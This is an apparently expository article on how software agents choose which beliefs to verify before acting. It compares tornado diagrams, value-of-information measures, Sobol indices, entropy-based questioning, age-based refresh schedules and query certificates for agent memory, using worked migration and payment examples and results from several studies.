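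A software agent can also change an input and rerun the calculation to find out what its choice depends on, instead of relying on a language model's own explanation of that choice.

### Inputs that move every action together

The exchange rate has the second-widest bar even though it changes the value of both actions equally. SmartOrg's textbook warns that the largest uncertainties often affect all options equally and tend to be macroeconomic.

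Charting the difference between the two actions fixes this. "Go" minus "wait" is 100 at every exchange rate, so the exchange rate's bar disappears, while the other three keep their widths. The practice is established, and Johnson and Tani's handbook chapter *Perform Probabilistic Analysis and Identify Insights* has a section on a "Delta EV" tornado diagram, where *delta* means difference and *EV* means expected value. The chart also gains a switching point at zero, where the two actions are equally good. TreeAge's *Tornado*, from the manual for a decision-modelling program, states that a bar passing through zero means that a different strategy becomes the better one.

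With more than two actions, looking only at the favourite's tornado diagram can lead an analyst to research an uncertainty that doesn't affect the choice and ignore one that does. SmartOrg's device maker was choosing between keeping its existing products, upgrading one of them, and designing a new one. The new design had the highest expected value, at $25 million, and the upgrade was close behind. In the new design's diagram, growth in selling prices had the third-widest bar out of thirteen, yet perfect information about it was worth nothing, because a change in prices would not have altered the choice. The bar for one technology's share of the future market was only ninth, but knowing that share was worth $0.7 million, the third-highest value among the seven uncertainties in the final analysis. The upgrade was quite sensitive to that share, so learning it could show that the upgrade was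 the better choice.

### What the base case hides

In the migration example, charting the difference between going ahead and waiting removes the exchange rate but still understates the value of checking traffic. That check is worth 3, but the chart suggests that no traffic report could change the decision. With every other belief held true, going ahead beats waiting by 100 in low traffic and by 50 in high traffic, so the traffic bar never reaches zero.

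The base case causes this error because it leaves out the losses that the backup and the price might bring. With those losses included at their average, the traffic bar runs from 40 to −10 and now crosses zero, while the price bar runs from 45 to 5 and doesn't. In this example, a chart of the difference with the other inputs at their *average* effect correctly shows which single checks have any value. But the agent needs probabilities to calculate those averages, and avoiding probabilities was a large part of the tornado diagram's appeal.

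Rare failures cause another problem. If the agent follows the textbook and uses the 10th and 90th percentiles, the backup is complete at both, because it fails only 4% of the time. Its bar then has no width, so the chart doesn't show the most valuable check in the example. O'Reilly's *How to Develop a Tornado Graph*, an extract from Charlesworth's book, avoids this by having analysts run a yes-or-no input as a success and then as a failure, however likely each is. The backup's bar is then 1,000 wide again. But it would be just as wide if the chance of a bad backup were one in a million, and the check would then be worth less than a thousandth of a unit. SmartOrg's textbook acknowledges a similar problem in its own case, where the new design had a 10% chance of technical failure and the bar for its technical success distorted the measure of each input's share.

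Varying one input at a time also misses anything that happens only when two inputs change together. Suppose that the 4% chance of a bad backup comes from two independent copies, each with a 20% chance of being corrupt, and that the agent needs only one good copy. With the second copy held good, it makes no difference whether the first is corrupt, so its bar has no width. The same is true of the second. But checking the first copy is worth a lot:

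- If it is good (80%), the backup is safe and going ahead is worth 65.
- If it is corrupt (20%), there is a 20% chance of losing 1,000. Going ahead is worth −135, so the agent waits.

The check is therefore worth 0.8 × 65 − 25 = 27. Redundant safeguards are common in the systems that software agents look after, and a tornado diagram can make each safeguard look unimportant.

Analysts still rely on one-at-a-time methods. *Sensitivity analysis in real options studies* (Kozlova and Yeomans, 2026) reviewed 131 papers that used sensitivity analysis when valuing investments a manager can delay, expand or abandon. Two thirds of the papers varied one input at a time, and only four used methods that vary all the inputs together and measure how much each contributes. Kozlova and Yeomans point out that even when revenue is just price times quantity, the two inputs have a joint effect that one-at-a-time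 changes can't capture.

### A throat-cancer decision reanalysed

Felli and Hazen (1999), in *A Bayesian Approach to Sensitivity Analysis*, compared a conventional sensitivity analysis with the value of information in a real medical decision. The decision came from a 1987 study by Plante and colleagues, which compared treatments for cancer of the pyriform sinus, part of the throat. Surgery followed by radiation was the best option, at 108 quality-adjusted weeks, which are weeks of survival marked down for poor health.

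Plante and colleagues looked for thresholds, the parameter values at which a different treatment would become best. They judged the choice of treatment to be quite sensitive to how much the combined treatment improves disease-free survival over surgery alone, and somewhat sensitive to the risk of dying from surgery, the chance of disease-free survival after surgery, and the quality of life after surgery and after radiation.

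Felli and Hazen gave the uncertain parameters probability distributions and used simulation to estimate how much learning each one would improve a doctor's choice. Learning any one of the five flagged parameters was worth less than 1.2% of the 108 weeks, or about 1.3 weeks. The most valuable single parameter to learn was the chance of disease-free survival after radiation alone, which Plante and colleagues had not flagged. Perfect information on all the parameters together was worth about 6 weeks, or 5.6%.

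Felli and Hazen chose the distributions themselves, based on the ranges and comments in the original article, and assumed that the parameters were independent. Different distributions would have given different values. Felli and Hazen also let the decision maker judge how many weeks would be significant, and a patient might consider 1.3 weeks a meaningful gain. Thresholds may not be why the parameter was missed, since Felli and Hazen don't list it among those that Plante and colleagues varied.

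The study also didn't test tornado diagrams, so it is only indirect evidence about them. A threshold analysis measures how far an input must move to change the decision, while a tornado diagram shows how far the input moves the payoff. Both methods leave out part of what determines the value of a check. Felli and Hazen express that value as the probability that the information changes the decision, multiplied by the average gain when it does. This is 0.04 × 935 for the backup and 0.3 × 10 for traffic.

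A measure that covers only the probability of changing the decision can also mislead. In *Sensitivity Analysis and the Expected Value of Perfect Information* (1998), Felli and Hazen revisited three published medical problems and argued that such measures "can dramatically overstate" sensitivity, because changing the decision often gains little. The migrating agent would make the same mistake if it checked traffic before the backup because traffic was more likely to change its decision.

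### Adding the odds to the chart

Felli and Hazen's later paper *Javelin Diagrams* adds the probability of a decision change and the value of information to a tornado diagram. Detilleux (2004), in a veterinary paper also called *Javelin diagrams*, explains how to read the resulting chart. The javelin runs from the lowest possible gain to the highest, and its head covers only the positive gains. The head's height is the likelihood of a gain, and its area is the average gain.

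For the migration, the gain is how much better the agent would do by waiting than by going ahead. The last column averages this gain, counting it as zero on nights when waiting is no better.

| Input | Gain from waiting instead | Chance that waiting is better | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| The backup is complete | −65 to 935 | 4% | 37.4 |
| Traffic will be low | −40 to 10 | 30% | 3 |
| The licence price is unchanged | −45 to −5 | 0 | 0 |
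| Exchange rate | −25 throughout | 0 | 0 |

The backup has a very long javelin with a low head, and traffic has a short one with a higher head. The licence price has no head, even though its javelin is almost as long as traffic's.

Another repair keeps the tornado diagram's layout but puts the inputs with the highest value of information at the top. Awotwe, Paulden and colleagues (2016), in *Probabilistic One-Way Sensitivity Analysis*, used nested simulation loops to plot, for each input, the differences in value between two genomic tests for early breast cancer, with a vertical line at the switching point. When the health service would pay £20,000 for a given health benefit, only one of the three inputs contributed to uncertainty about the decision, but at £30,000 all three did. An agent's ranking could likewise become out of date if the payoffs change, even when its beliefs and their odds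 stay the same.

Software now makes such charts easy to produce. BCEA, a package for health economists, draws a "sort of Tornado diagram" of the value of information on each parameter. Its documentation warns that these values can't simply be added together, as was also true of traffic and the licence price. The University of Sheffield's *SAVI* estimates the same kind of values from saved simulation results. An analyst who has already run a simulation with sensible probabilities therefore has little reason to rank inputs by the width of their bars in an ordinary tornado diagram.

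### Varying all the inputs together

Global sensitivity analysis handles joint effects by running the model many times, drawing new random values for all the inputs each time, and measuring how much each input contributes to the spread of the results. The most common measures are Sobol indices, which divide up the outcome's variance (its average squared distance from its mean). An input's first-order index is the share of the variance it explains alone. Its total index also includes the share it explains in combination with other inputs.

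Each of the two copies of the backup alone explains about 17% of the variance in the backup loss. The remaining 67% comes from the two failing together, so each has a total index of about 83%. A global analysis would therefore show that both copies are important, although the tornado diagram had no bar for either.

But Sobol indices describe the outcome, and an input can have a large effect on the outcome without affecting the decision. In the original example, the backup explains 78% of the variance in the value of going ahead, the exchange rate is still second at 20%, and traffic and the licence price explain about 1% each. Using the difference in value between the actions removes the exchange rate but leaves traffic and the licence price nearly level, at 1.3% and 1.0%, even though only the traffic check has any value.

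*Sensitivity measures for engineering and environmental decision support* (Straub, Betz and colleagues, 2025) reports the same problem in a much larger model. The model estimated the chance that erosion would expose buried nuclear waste within a million years at each of three candidate sites in Switzerland. The rate at which the rock was rising had large Sobol indices at every site. But a higher rate raised the risk at all three, and the same site remained the safest whatever the rate, so learning the rate had no value. None of the other uncertain inputs had any value of information either, so more research would not have changed the choice on this criterion, which was one of thirteen in the full selection.

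Their other case was a flood basin on the Danube with an expected net benefit of €6.8 million. Of the inputs they discuss, indirect flood damage was the most important, with a Sobol index of 0.34, and resolving the uncertainty about it was worth €215,000. They then cut the discount rate from 2% to 1%, which gives more weight to benefits in the distant future. The expected net benefit rose to €27.7 million, and the value of resolving any single input fell to practically zero, because building the basin was now almost certainly right. The Sobol indices stayed the same, so an agent that ranked its checks by them could not tell that it could stop checking.

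The first-order Sobol index gives the right ranking for one kind of decision, which is choosing a number when the loss grows with the square of the error. Straub and colleagues show that the index then equals an input's share of the value of perfect information. An agent that has to report a best estimate of next month's traffic might face such a loss. The choice between going and waiting is different, because it changes only when the advantage of one action over the other falls below zero.

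### Using a tornado diagram as a first screen

A tornado diagram is most reliable for ruling checks out. Suppose there are two actions, the effects of the inputs add up, and each bar covers every value the input could take. Let *d* be the average advantage of the preferred action and *w* the width of an input's bar on the chart of the difference. If *w* is no larger than *d*, learning that input alone can't change the decision. If *w* is larger, a perfect check is worth at most

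(*w* − *d*)² / (4*w*)

This limit comes from assuming that the input is always at one end of its bar or the other, with whatever odds and position make the check most valuable.

In the migration example, *d* is 25, and the limit is about 238 for the backup, 3.1 for traffic and 1.4 for the licence price. If every check costs 5, the agent can rule out separate checks of traffic and the price without knowing how likely either belief is to be false. It needs careful odds only for the backup. But it still needs a rough figure for *d*, which depends on those same odds, so it should try a few plausible values before ruling out any checks. If *d* were 5, the limit for traffic would be about 10, and the agent would have to keep traffic on the list.

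The agent should also be careful with inputs that it could check together. The combined bar for traffic and the licence price is 90 wide, which gives a limit of 11.7, so a single query that settled both at a cost of 5 would pass the screen. The agent would then need the odds to work out that settling the pair is worth only 4.5, so it should skip the query. When the effects aren't additive, as with the two copies of the backup, the formula doesn't apply, and the agent should vary the related inputs together before ruling any of them out.

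## Checking whatever is most uncertain or oldest

A tornado diagram shows how large a loss would be, but not how likely it is. Another group of rules considers uncertainty or age and leaves out the size of the loss. Under these rules, the agent checks any belief it isn't confident about, asks the question that will reduce its uncertainty most, or rechecks a fact once enough time has passed. The agent needs no payoffs or list of actions to do this.

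The main argument for checking the most uncertain or oldest belief is that the agent doesn't need to know what a correct belief will be worth. An assistant building up a memory of its user doesn't know what the user will want next month, so it can't calculate the value of a correct phone number, but it can see that the number is two years old. The same rule works for repaying a friend, playing a guessing game or diagnosing a rash, while the expected value rule would need new payoffs for each.

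### Confidence thresholds

The simplest version is to set a minimum confidence and check every belief below it. The survey *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) describes one such agent, UALA. UALA answers a question directly if its confidence is above a threshold, which its developers chose using a small set of examples, and otherwise uses tools such as search. This avoids unnecessary tool calls and keeps unreliable search results from affecting its answers to questions the model can already answer.

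The migrating agent is 96% confident about the backup, 70% about traffic and 50% about the licence price. With a threshold of 90%, it would check traffic and the price but not the backup. With any threshold high enough for it to check the backup, such as 97%, it would also check the other two.

A single confidence threshold is right only if the possible losses are similar for every belief. The assistant that repays a friend should check a fact when the chance that the fact has changed is above *c*/(*L* − *S*). Suppose it loses 1 unit by checking (*c*) and 10 by starting over (*S*). If it would lose 20 by acting on a stale belief (*L*), it should check once its confidence drops below 90%. If it would lose 1,010, it should check below 99.9%.

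KnowNo, a robot planner described in *Maximizing LLM Utility While Managing LLM Fallibility* (2026), sets its threshold more carefully. A language model proposes several next actions and scores each one. The developers run it on example instructions whose correct actions they know, then choose a threshold that the correct action passes as often as the user requires. The robot acts if only one action passes and otherwise asks the user to choose. A user could require a higher success rate for dangerous work, but at any one setting all failures count equally, whether the robot drops a sponge or a knife.

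Thresholds also work only if the confidence figure is accurate. According to *Proxy Confidence* (2026), a model's stated confidence is least reliable on the errors it is confident about, and a threshold lets those errors through. The staff at GitLab, for example, would have reported high confidence in their backups. *Consistency Is Not Correction* (2026) found a more basic problem in its tests of language-model agents, which was that the confidence gate almost never fired. Most of the improvement could be obtained by asking the model several times and taking a vote.

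### Entropy and information gain

Entropy measures uncertainty in bits. For a belief with probability *p* of being false, it is

*H*(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*)

An agent's uncertainty about a yes-or-no question is 1 bit at even odds and zero when the agent is certain. Answering a question with even odds settles that one bit, so three such questions can pick out one of eight equally likely answers.

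The information gain of a check is the belief's entropy before the check minus its average entropy afterwards. Choudhury, Williamson and colleagues (2025), in *BED-LLM*, trace the use of information gain for choosing experiments to the statistician Dennis Lindley, who proposed it in 1956. A perfect check removes all of a belief's entropy, so in the migration example the gain from each check equals the entropy of the belief being checked.

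| Belief or uncertainty | Chance it is false | Information gain (bits) | Value of the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| The licence price is unchanged | 50% | 1 | 0 |
| Exchange rate | even odds, up or down | 1 | 0 |
| Traffic will be low | 30% | 0.88 | 3 |
| The backup is complete | 4% | 0.24 | 37.4 |

The ranking is almost exactly backwards. It puts the backup, the belief most worth checking, last, behind two checks that are worth nothing. An agent limited to three checks would never check the backup and would gain only 4.5, the value of knowing traffic and the price together. Howard's objection to Shannon's measure applies here, since any unlikely disaster will rank low however large the loss would be.

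Information gain is more useful for comparing two checks of the same belief. If the quick backup test never raises a false alarm, it gains 0.18 bits, compared with 0.24 for the full restore. Ranking the two checks by value of information gives the same order.

### When the two measures agree

Choudhury and colleagues explain that an experimenter can choose whichever experiment has the highest expected utility, and that information gain is only the most common choice of utility. Information gain exactly equals the value of information for one kind of agent, which has to report probabilities and whose payoff is the logarithm of the probability it gave to the truth.

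The rankings also agree if the agent must report a list of independent yes-or-no facts and every error causes the same loss. A perfect check is then worth that loss multiplied by *p* or 1 − *p*, whichever is smaller, and this value increases with entropy. If the migrating agent only had to fill in a status report, with a loss of 10 for each wrong entry, checking the price would be worth 5, traffic 3 and the backup 0.4.

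Information gain also suits Twenty Questions, in which a player has to identify a hidden item and all wrong guesses are equally bad. With eight candidates and three questions, a player who halves the list each time will always find the item. A player who asks about one candidate at a time ("Is it a horse?") and then guesses will find it half the time. Halving the list has this advantage because the player can ask more questions afterwards. With eight candidates and one question left, both kinds of question give a one-in-four chance of guessing correctly, although halving the list gains 1 bit of information and asking about a single candidate gains 0.54.

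When some errors do more harm than others, choosing what to check by information gain can be arbitrarily worse than the best choice. *Search as Computation Allocation* (2026) proves this with an agent that must guess two hidden facts and can check only one. The first is a coin toss that hardly matters, and the second is probably false but would do much more harm if guessed wrong. An agent that maximises information gain always checks the coin toss, because it is more uncertain. If the second fact has a 10% chance of being true and an error about it does 500 times as much harm, the agent gets 1% of the value it could have had.

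One partial repair is to count only information about which action is best. This works for the migration, where going ahead is best exactly when the backup is complete, so only the backup check provides any such information. But it gives the traffic check a score of zero, even though that check is worth 3 to an agent that can't test the backup. It doesn't help with the coin toss either, because the proof already measures information about the best decision.

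### Language models that choose informative questions

The method Choudhury and colleagues tested, also called BED-LLM, has a language model play Twenty Questions in four repeated steps:

1. The model lists possible answers, and the program discards any that conflict with the replies so far.
2. The model proposes several questions.
3. For each question, the model estimates how likely each reply would be if each possible answer were the true one. The program uses these estimates to calculate the information gain.
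4. The program asks the question with the highest gain and records the reply.

The third step matters because an unpredictable reply isn't always informative. In the paper's illustration, the hidden answer is a famous man born in the twentieth century. The model's predictions are about equally uncertain for whether he is European and whether he prefers thrash metal to death metal. Asking whether he is European gains 0.80 bits, while asking about his taste in metal gains 0.01, because the model couldn't predict his taste even if given the man's identity.

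Across six models and three sets of 100 hidden items, BED-LLM raised the success rate by an average of 37 percentage points over prompting the model for a good question. With OpenAI's GPT-4o, the success rate on animals rose from 45% to 93%. When GPT-4o chose from the same kind of question list without the calculation, it reached 70%. The method also improved film recommendations after five questions about a simulated user's tastes.

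Kriz, Berthon and colleagues (2026), in *Amortizing Sequential Experimental Design in Reasoning LLMs*, later found smaller gains when they tried BED-LLM on a small recent model. It did only modestly better than the same model reasoning unaided, and in some categories it did worse than the model answering without reasoning. It was also slow, taking about 40 minutes per game. The researchers then trained the model to ask informative questions directly, using a larger model to judge the likely replies. This version took 39 seconds per game and won more often.

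Training of this kind may help outside games, but the evidence is thin. After Kriz and colleagues trained a model on a disease-guessing game, its accuracy at diagnosing simulated patients by questioning them rose from 90.5% to 94.7% on skin conditions (four more correct diagnoses out of 95) and from 84.8% to 90.2% in other specialties (five more out of 92). In *Amortising Bayesian Experimental Design for Sequential Information Gathering in LLMs*, Hartmann, Harvey and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on ordinary Twenty Questions and more than doubled its success at the game. On simulated patients from the same benchmark, its accuracy rose only from 46.7% to 47.6%, and a larger model's barely changed.

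*Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes the test closest to an agent's normal work. Deng and colleagues trained a small model to interrupt a customer service agent with a question when the customer's request was unclear. The average success rate of five agents on retail and airline tasks rose from 23.6% to 27.3%, with about 1.2 questions per task. A larger model without this training, used in the same role, asked 2.6 questions per task and slightly lowered the success rate. Success also fell again when Deng and colleagues allowed too many questions, and they suspect that the extra conversation distracted the agent.

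These tasks all treated errors as equally serious. Every wrong animal counted the same, the medical tests scored a missed cancer the same as a misnamed rash, and Deng and colleagues scored each task pass or fail. The methods helped models find out what was true, which is what information gain measures. An agent using one of them for the migration would still ask about the licence price first.

Information gain also depends on which possibilities the agent considers. Kriz and colleagues trained one version of their model using only mammals and then had it play with all animals. Asking "Is it a mammal?" had provided no information in training because the answer was always yes. This version did worse than the untrained model on animals that weren't mammals.

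### Rechecking by age

Age is an indirect measure of doubt. If a fact changes at random, *r* times a day on average, the chance that it has changed *t* days after the last check is

1 − e^(−*rt*)

Suppose an agent rechecks each fact after 60 days. By then, a fact that changes about once a year has a 15% chance of being stale, and one that changes about once a week is almost certainly stale. The agent could instead recheck each fact when its chance of being stale reaches 10%, after about 38 days for the first and 18 hours for the second. It would then check each fact in proportion to how often it changes.

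Checking whatever is most uncertain or oldest is a poor way to use a fixed budget. Cho and Garcia-Molina's *Synchronizing a Database to Improve Freshness* studies the problem for search engines, which keep copies of web pages and can revisit only so many each day. In its simplest example, one page changes nine times a day, once in each ninth of the day, and another changes once a day. The exact times are unknown.

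Suppose the search engine can make one visit a day. If it visits the slow page at midday, there is a one-half chance that the page has already changed, in which case the new copy will be correct for the remaining half day. The expected benefit is 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4 of a day. If it visits the fast page in the middle of one of its nine periods, the chance is again one half, but the new copy stays correct for only another eighteenth of a day. The expected benefit is 1/2 × 1/18 = 1/36 of a day, one ninth as much.

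With ten visits a day, the results are as follows.

| How the visits are divided | Fast page | Slow page | Benefit in days |
|---|---|---|---|
| In proportion to change rate | 9 | 1 | 36/72 |
| Equally | 5 | 5 | 40/72 |
| Best division | 7 | 3 | 41/72 |

Each visit to the fast page adds 1/36 of a day. The first visit to the slow page adds 9/36, the second 3/36, the third 1.5/36 and the fourth 0.9/36. The search engine should therefore visit the slow page three times and use the other seven visits on the fast one. Proportional visiting stops after one visit to the slow page, so it misses the second and third, which each add more than a visit to the fast page.

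Cho and Garcia-Molina prove that, for any mix of change rates, equal visiting keeps copies correct more of the time on average than proportional visiting. When changes come at random and visits at regular intervals, a copy is correct for a fraction (1 − e^(−*x*))/*x* of the time, where *x* is the average number of changes between visits. Proportional visiting makes *x* the same for every page. If ten visits are split proportionally between the two pages above, each copy is correct 63% of the time. With five visits each, the fast page falls to 46% but the slow one rises to 91%, for an average of 69%.

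It may be best never to visit some pages. In another example, five pages change one, two, three, four and five times a day, and the search engine can make five visits a day. The best plan visits each of the first four between 1.1 and 1.4 times a day and never visits the fifth, because a new copy would soon be out of date. Cho and Garcia-Molina also crawled about 720,000 real pages daily for four months in 1999. They used the observed change rates to predict that, with monthly visits on average, copies would be correct 12% of the time with proportional visiting, 57% with equal visiting and 62% with the best plan.

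### What the refresh results assume

These calculations treat every page as equally important. If an error on the fast page mattered more than nine times as much as one on the slow page, the single daily visit should go to the fast page instead. Azar, Horvitz and colleagues (2018), in *Tractable near-optimal policies for crawling*, solved the problem for pages of unequal importance. For a page with importance *m* and change rate *r*, if visits come at random times, the best visiting rate is

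√(*m* × *r* / *k*) − *r*

or zero if this is negative. The constant *k* is set so that the visits add up to the budget. A page gets no visits if its importance divided by its change rate is *k* or less.

An agent could use this formula to maintain its memory, but it would have to supply each fact's importance. If it used the loss from a false belief, it would give the licence price an importance of 40, even though checking the price can't change the decision to migrate. To get suitable weights, the agent would have to work out which facts affect its choices and by how much, which is the work a rule based on age was supposed to avoid.

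The calculations also assume that someone might need a page at any moment, so a new copy is useful only while it stays correct. An agent that checks a fact right before acting needs it to be correct only at that moment. Suppose the agent last checked two facts a day ago, one that changes nine times a day and one that changes once a day, and an error about either would do equal harm. The fast-changing fact is almost certainly stale, while the other has a 63% chance of being stale. If the agent has one check left before it acts, it should check the fast-changing fact, even though the search engine with one visit a day should ignore a page that changes that often.

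## Checking the premises of an action every time

An agent can also skip the ranking, store each conclusion with the few facts it depends on, and check those facts against the live system whenever it is about to reuse the conclusion. It doesn't have to estimate how often phone numbers are reassigned, because it looks up the number before it pays. It would also check the migration's backup, which a rule based on uncertainty would leave until last.

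The migration has three premises: the backup, the traffic and the licence price. An agent that tests all three and then picks the best action gains no more than it would by testing only the backup, so it wastes effort on the other two.

The result of checking also depends on how the agent responds to a false premise. If it migrated only when all three beliefs were true, it would go ahead on 33.6% of nights and average 33.6. If it instead reconsidered the decision whenever a belief was false, it would average 62.4, because a higher licence price is no reason to cancel. An agent that can make only one check needs a further rule for choosing it, such as starting with memories that state a limit.

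### Truth maintenance

The idea of recording what each belief rests on goes back to Jon Doyle's 1979 paper *A Truth Maintenance System*. A truth maintenance system is a program that tracks beliefs for a larger reasoning program. *Reason Maintenance and Belief Revision* (Doyle, 1992) describes how it works. Each recorded reason has three parts: the beliefs that must be held, the beliefs that must *not* be held, and the conclusion. The system keeps a conclusion only while some non-circular chain of reasons supports it. When the system drops a premise, it also drops the conclusion, unless an independent argument still supports it.

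The "must not be held" part lets the system make assumptions. The staff at GitLab were in effect making an assumption of this kind, that the backups existed as long as no failure alert had arrived. A truth maintenance system would have dropped this belief as soon as someone entered an alert. But the mail server rejected the alerts, so the system would have kept the belief. It can trace the consequences of a change only after the change has been entered.

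The philosopher Peter Gärdenfors objected that keeping track of the sources of beliefs takes far more effort than it is worth, because people seldom have to withdraw a justification. Doyle replied that Gärdenfors had not analyzed how much effort it takes. Gärdenfors preferred to rank beliefs by how reluctant one would be to give them up, but Doyle argued that a ranking containing the same information would take at least as much work to keep up to date. This answers the objection about effort, but if justifications seldom fail, checking them every time may still not be worthwhile.

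Doyle and Wellman (1990), in *Rational Distributed Reason Maintenance for Planning and Replanning of Large-Scale Activities*, proposed rechecking beliefs less often. Existing systems might reconsider every belief and every step of a plan after a single change, which seemed infeasible for very large plans. Under their proposal, if a fact changed often but the agent seldom used it, the program would not update the conclusions that depended on it. The part of the program that needed a conclusion would recheck its support just before use, "and then only if the risks of unjustified action are great enough." Some beliefs could go without current support if restoring it was not worth the effort.

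*Rationale-Based Monitoring for Planning in Dynamic Environments* (Veloso, Pollack and Cox, 1998) describes a planner that records the reasons for its planning decisions and monitors the facts involved in those reasons, instead of trying to follow every change in the world.

### Certificates made of queries

A truth maintenance system would not have helped the assistant that paid a stranger, because nobody told it that the phone number had passed to someone else. Ren and Zhang call this *silent* change, and their method for detecting it attaches a certificate to each stored conclusion. The certificate is a list of queries that read data without altering it, each with the answer it gave when the agent reached the conclusion. For the payment, it works as follows:

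1. The first time the assistant pays the friend, it stores the payment address, the query that looked up the phone number, and the contact details that the query returned.
2. When the user makes the request again, the program confirms that the stored address follows from the stored contact details. This takes no queries, and it catches notes that someone has corrupted or planted.
3. The program runs the lookup again and compares the new answer with the old one. This step doesn't use the language model.
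4. If the answers match, the assistant pays the stored address. If they differ, it works out the address from scratch and stores a new certificate.

The certificate covers whom to pay but not whether the payment has already happened, so the assistant still has to send the money each time.

An *exact* certificate includes everything that determines the conclusion, so if nothing in it has changed, the conclusion still holds. For the phone number, one lookup is enough. For a figure taken from a note, the certificate can store a hash of the note (a short code computed from its text), so that a single query detects any edit.

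Other conclusions depend on long lists. To confirm which song in a library has the most plays, an exact certificate must include every song's play count. Ren and Zhang's partial certificate records which songs are in the library but stores the play counts of only the top three. It detects a song being added or removed, and any change to the top three counts. But if the eighth song overtakes the first while everything else stays the same, the certificate still passes and the agent gives the wrong answer. Ren and Zhang tried 18 tasks with changes like this. The partial certificates missed all 18, using 8.8 queries each on average, and the exact ones caught all 18, using 27.6.

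### The StaleWorld test

To measure how much silent change harms agents with memories, Ren and Zhang built StaleWorld, a set of 787 tasks in a simulation of everyday apps such as a music player, a payment service, email and notes. An agent attempts each task six times. The apps reset before every attempt, but the agent keeps its memory. In one version of the test, the researchers alter the database after the third attempt, which changes the right answer or the right target for an action from then on. Nothing the agent reads mentions the alteration. In the control version, the database stays the same. The same model attempts both versions with the same limits, so the researchers can separate the harm done by the change from the difficulty of the task.

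The table shows results on attempts four to six for 700 of the tasks. Ren and Zhang had written code by hand to build certificates for nearly all of these tasks. The attempts used a Qwen model with 27 billion parameters. Cost combines system queries, model calls and the amount of text processed.

| Method | Accuracy if nothing changed | Accuracy after a change | Wrong-target actions after a change | Cost per success after a change |
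|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary retrieval memory | 0.834 | 0.184 | 143 | 379.1 |
| Basic certificates | 0.807 | 0.706 | 1 | 162.9 |
| No memory, solving afresh | 0.724 | 0.689 | 1 | 219.3 |
| Memory with perfect warning of changes | 0.807 | 0.719 | 1 | 127.2 |

With ordinary retrieval, the agent finds the old note and relies on it. On question tasks that it had solved before the change, it gave the outdated answer in all 1,260 attempts. On tasks that called for an action, it acted on the wrong target in 143 of 849 attempts, for example by paying a former recipient. Yet it completed 43% of those action attempts correctly, slightly more than the 41% for certificates, so a developer who compared only completion rates would have chosen ordinary retrieval despite its wrong-target actions.

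Basic certificates lost about ten points of accuracy after a change, but stale beliefs explain almost none of that loss. Even with perfect warning, the agent lost about nine points, because it had to solve the altered tasks again and often ran out of steps. Compared with solving afresh, certificates raised accuracy only slightly, from 0.689 to 0.706, but cut the cost per success by 25.7%. On the first attempt after the change, the agent with certificates did worse than the agent with no memory (0.657 against 0.701). It did better on the next two (0.731 against 0.683) because it had new certificates to use.

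The certificates also rejected all 537 conclusions that the changes had made false. This is limited evidence, because Ren and Zhang had confirmed beforehand that none of their handwritten certificates would accept an outdated answer after the planned change, and a real database can change in unplanned ways, as the test with the songs shows. The certificates' lack of false alarms is stronger evidence. They passed all 3,271 checks in which the researchers altered only unrelated records. In a separate simulation, a check that covered the whole state of the system raised false alarms in 41% of cases on questions about the top of a list.

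Repeating the same request six times makes memory look more useful than it usually is, so Ren and Zhang also put 56 tasks into one shared memory and reworded the requests. Retrieval still failed after changes, with an accuracy of 0.256 and 73 wrong-target actions. Certificates reached an accuracy of 0.798 with no wrong-target actions, but their saving over solving each task from scratch shrank to about 8% per success.

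In the main test, the program stored a conclusion only after a successful attempt, which favoured certificates. A deployed agent often can't tell whether it has succeeded. When the researchers removed this safeguard, accuracy after a change was 0.721, no worse than before. The program checked whether each conclusion followed from its own certificate, and this check blocked 1,392 inconsistent notes.

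### Certificates compared with expiry timers

A developer could avoid queries by letting every memory expire after a fixed time, the simplest way of rechecking by age. Ren and Zhang compared timers with certificates on 49 tasks, with ten attempts at each. Unrelated records changed first, then the relevant facts changed at points that varied by task. With the timers, the agent solved a task afresh once its stored solution was two, three or four attempts old.

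| Method | Accuracy after relevant changes | Accuracy over all ten attempts | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval, no expiry | 0.120 | 0.606 | 88.2 |
| Expires after two attempts | 0.696 | 0.812 | 112.9 |
| Expires after three attempts | 0.701 | 0.822 | 99.1 |
| Expires after four attempts | 0.658 | 0.800 | 91.3 |
| Extended certificates | 0.891 | 0.908 | 58.9 |

An agent that rechecks beliefs on a timer rechecks facts that haven't changed and misses changes that happen before the timer runs out. When only unrelated records were changing, the shortest timer led to 7.05 model calls per attempt, compared with 0.94 for certificates. A longer timer needed fewer model calls, but the agent acted on more stale beliefs.

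The last row of the table shows an extended version of the method, in which the program replays the code from an earlier success when a check passes, and shows the model the old and new facts when a check fails. In another comparison, on 100 tasks, these additions raised accuracy after a change only from 0.717 to 0.723, but when nothing had changed, they cut the cost from 82.7 to 54.5. So the method is probably more accurate than the timers because of checking, while much of its cost advantage comes from replaying code, which an agent with a timer could also do. All the tasks also shared one timer setting, and timers matched to how often each fact changes might have done better.

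### Trust, verify or solve again

The first section compared trusting a memory, checking it and starting over, on the assumption that reusing a good memory is free. In practice reuse has a cost too, which can be called *R*. Let *V* be the cost of verifying, and keep *p* for the chance of a change, *L* for the loss from a stale conclusion and *S* for the cost of solving the task again. If the certificate catches every change and solving again always works, the average costs are:

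- trust the memory: *R* + *pL*
- verify it, and solve again if the check fails: *V* + *pS* + (1 − *p*)*R*
- solve afresh every time: *S*

To compare verifying with trusting, subtract *R* from both sides and collect the terms in *p*. Verifying is cheaper when

*V* < *p*(*L* − *S* + *R*)

It is cheaper than solving afresh when

*V* < (1 − *p*)(*S* − *R*)

Suppose *V* = 1, *S* = 10, *R* = 0 and *L* = 100. Verifying then beats trusting when *p* is above 1/90 (about 1.1%), and beats solving from scratch when *p* is below 90%.

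| Chance of a change | Trust | Verify | Solve afresh |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.5 | 1.05 | 10 |
| 5% | 5 | 1.5 | 10 |
| 50% | 50 | 6 | 10 |
| 95% | 95 | 10.5 | 10 |

Each condition compares verifying with one alternative, trusting or solving afresh. Without a check, the agent would choose the alternative with the lower cost, so the smaller of the two right-hand sides is the value of information of a perfect check. In the example, this value peaks at 9 when *p* = 10%, where trusting and solving afresh both cost 10. If verifying cost 9 or more, it would never be the lowest-cost option.

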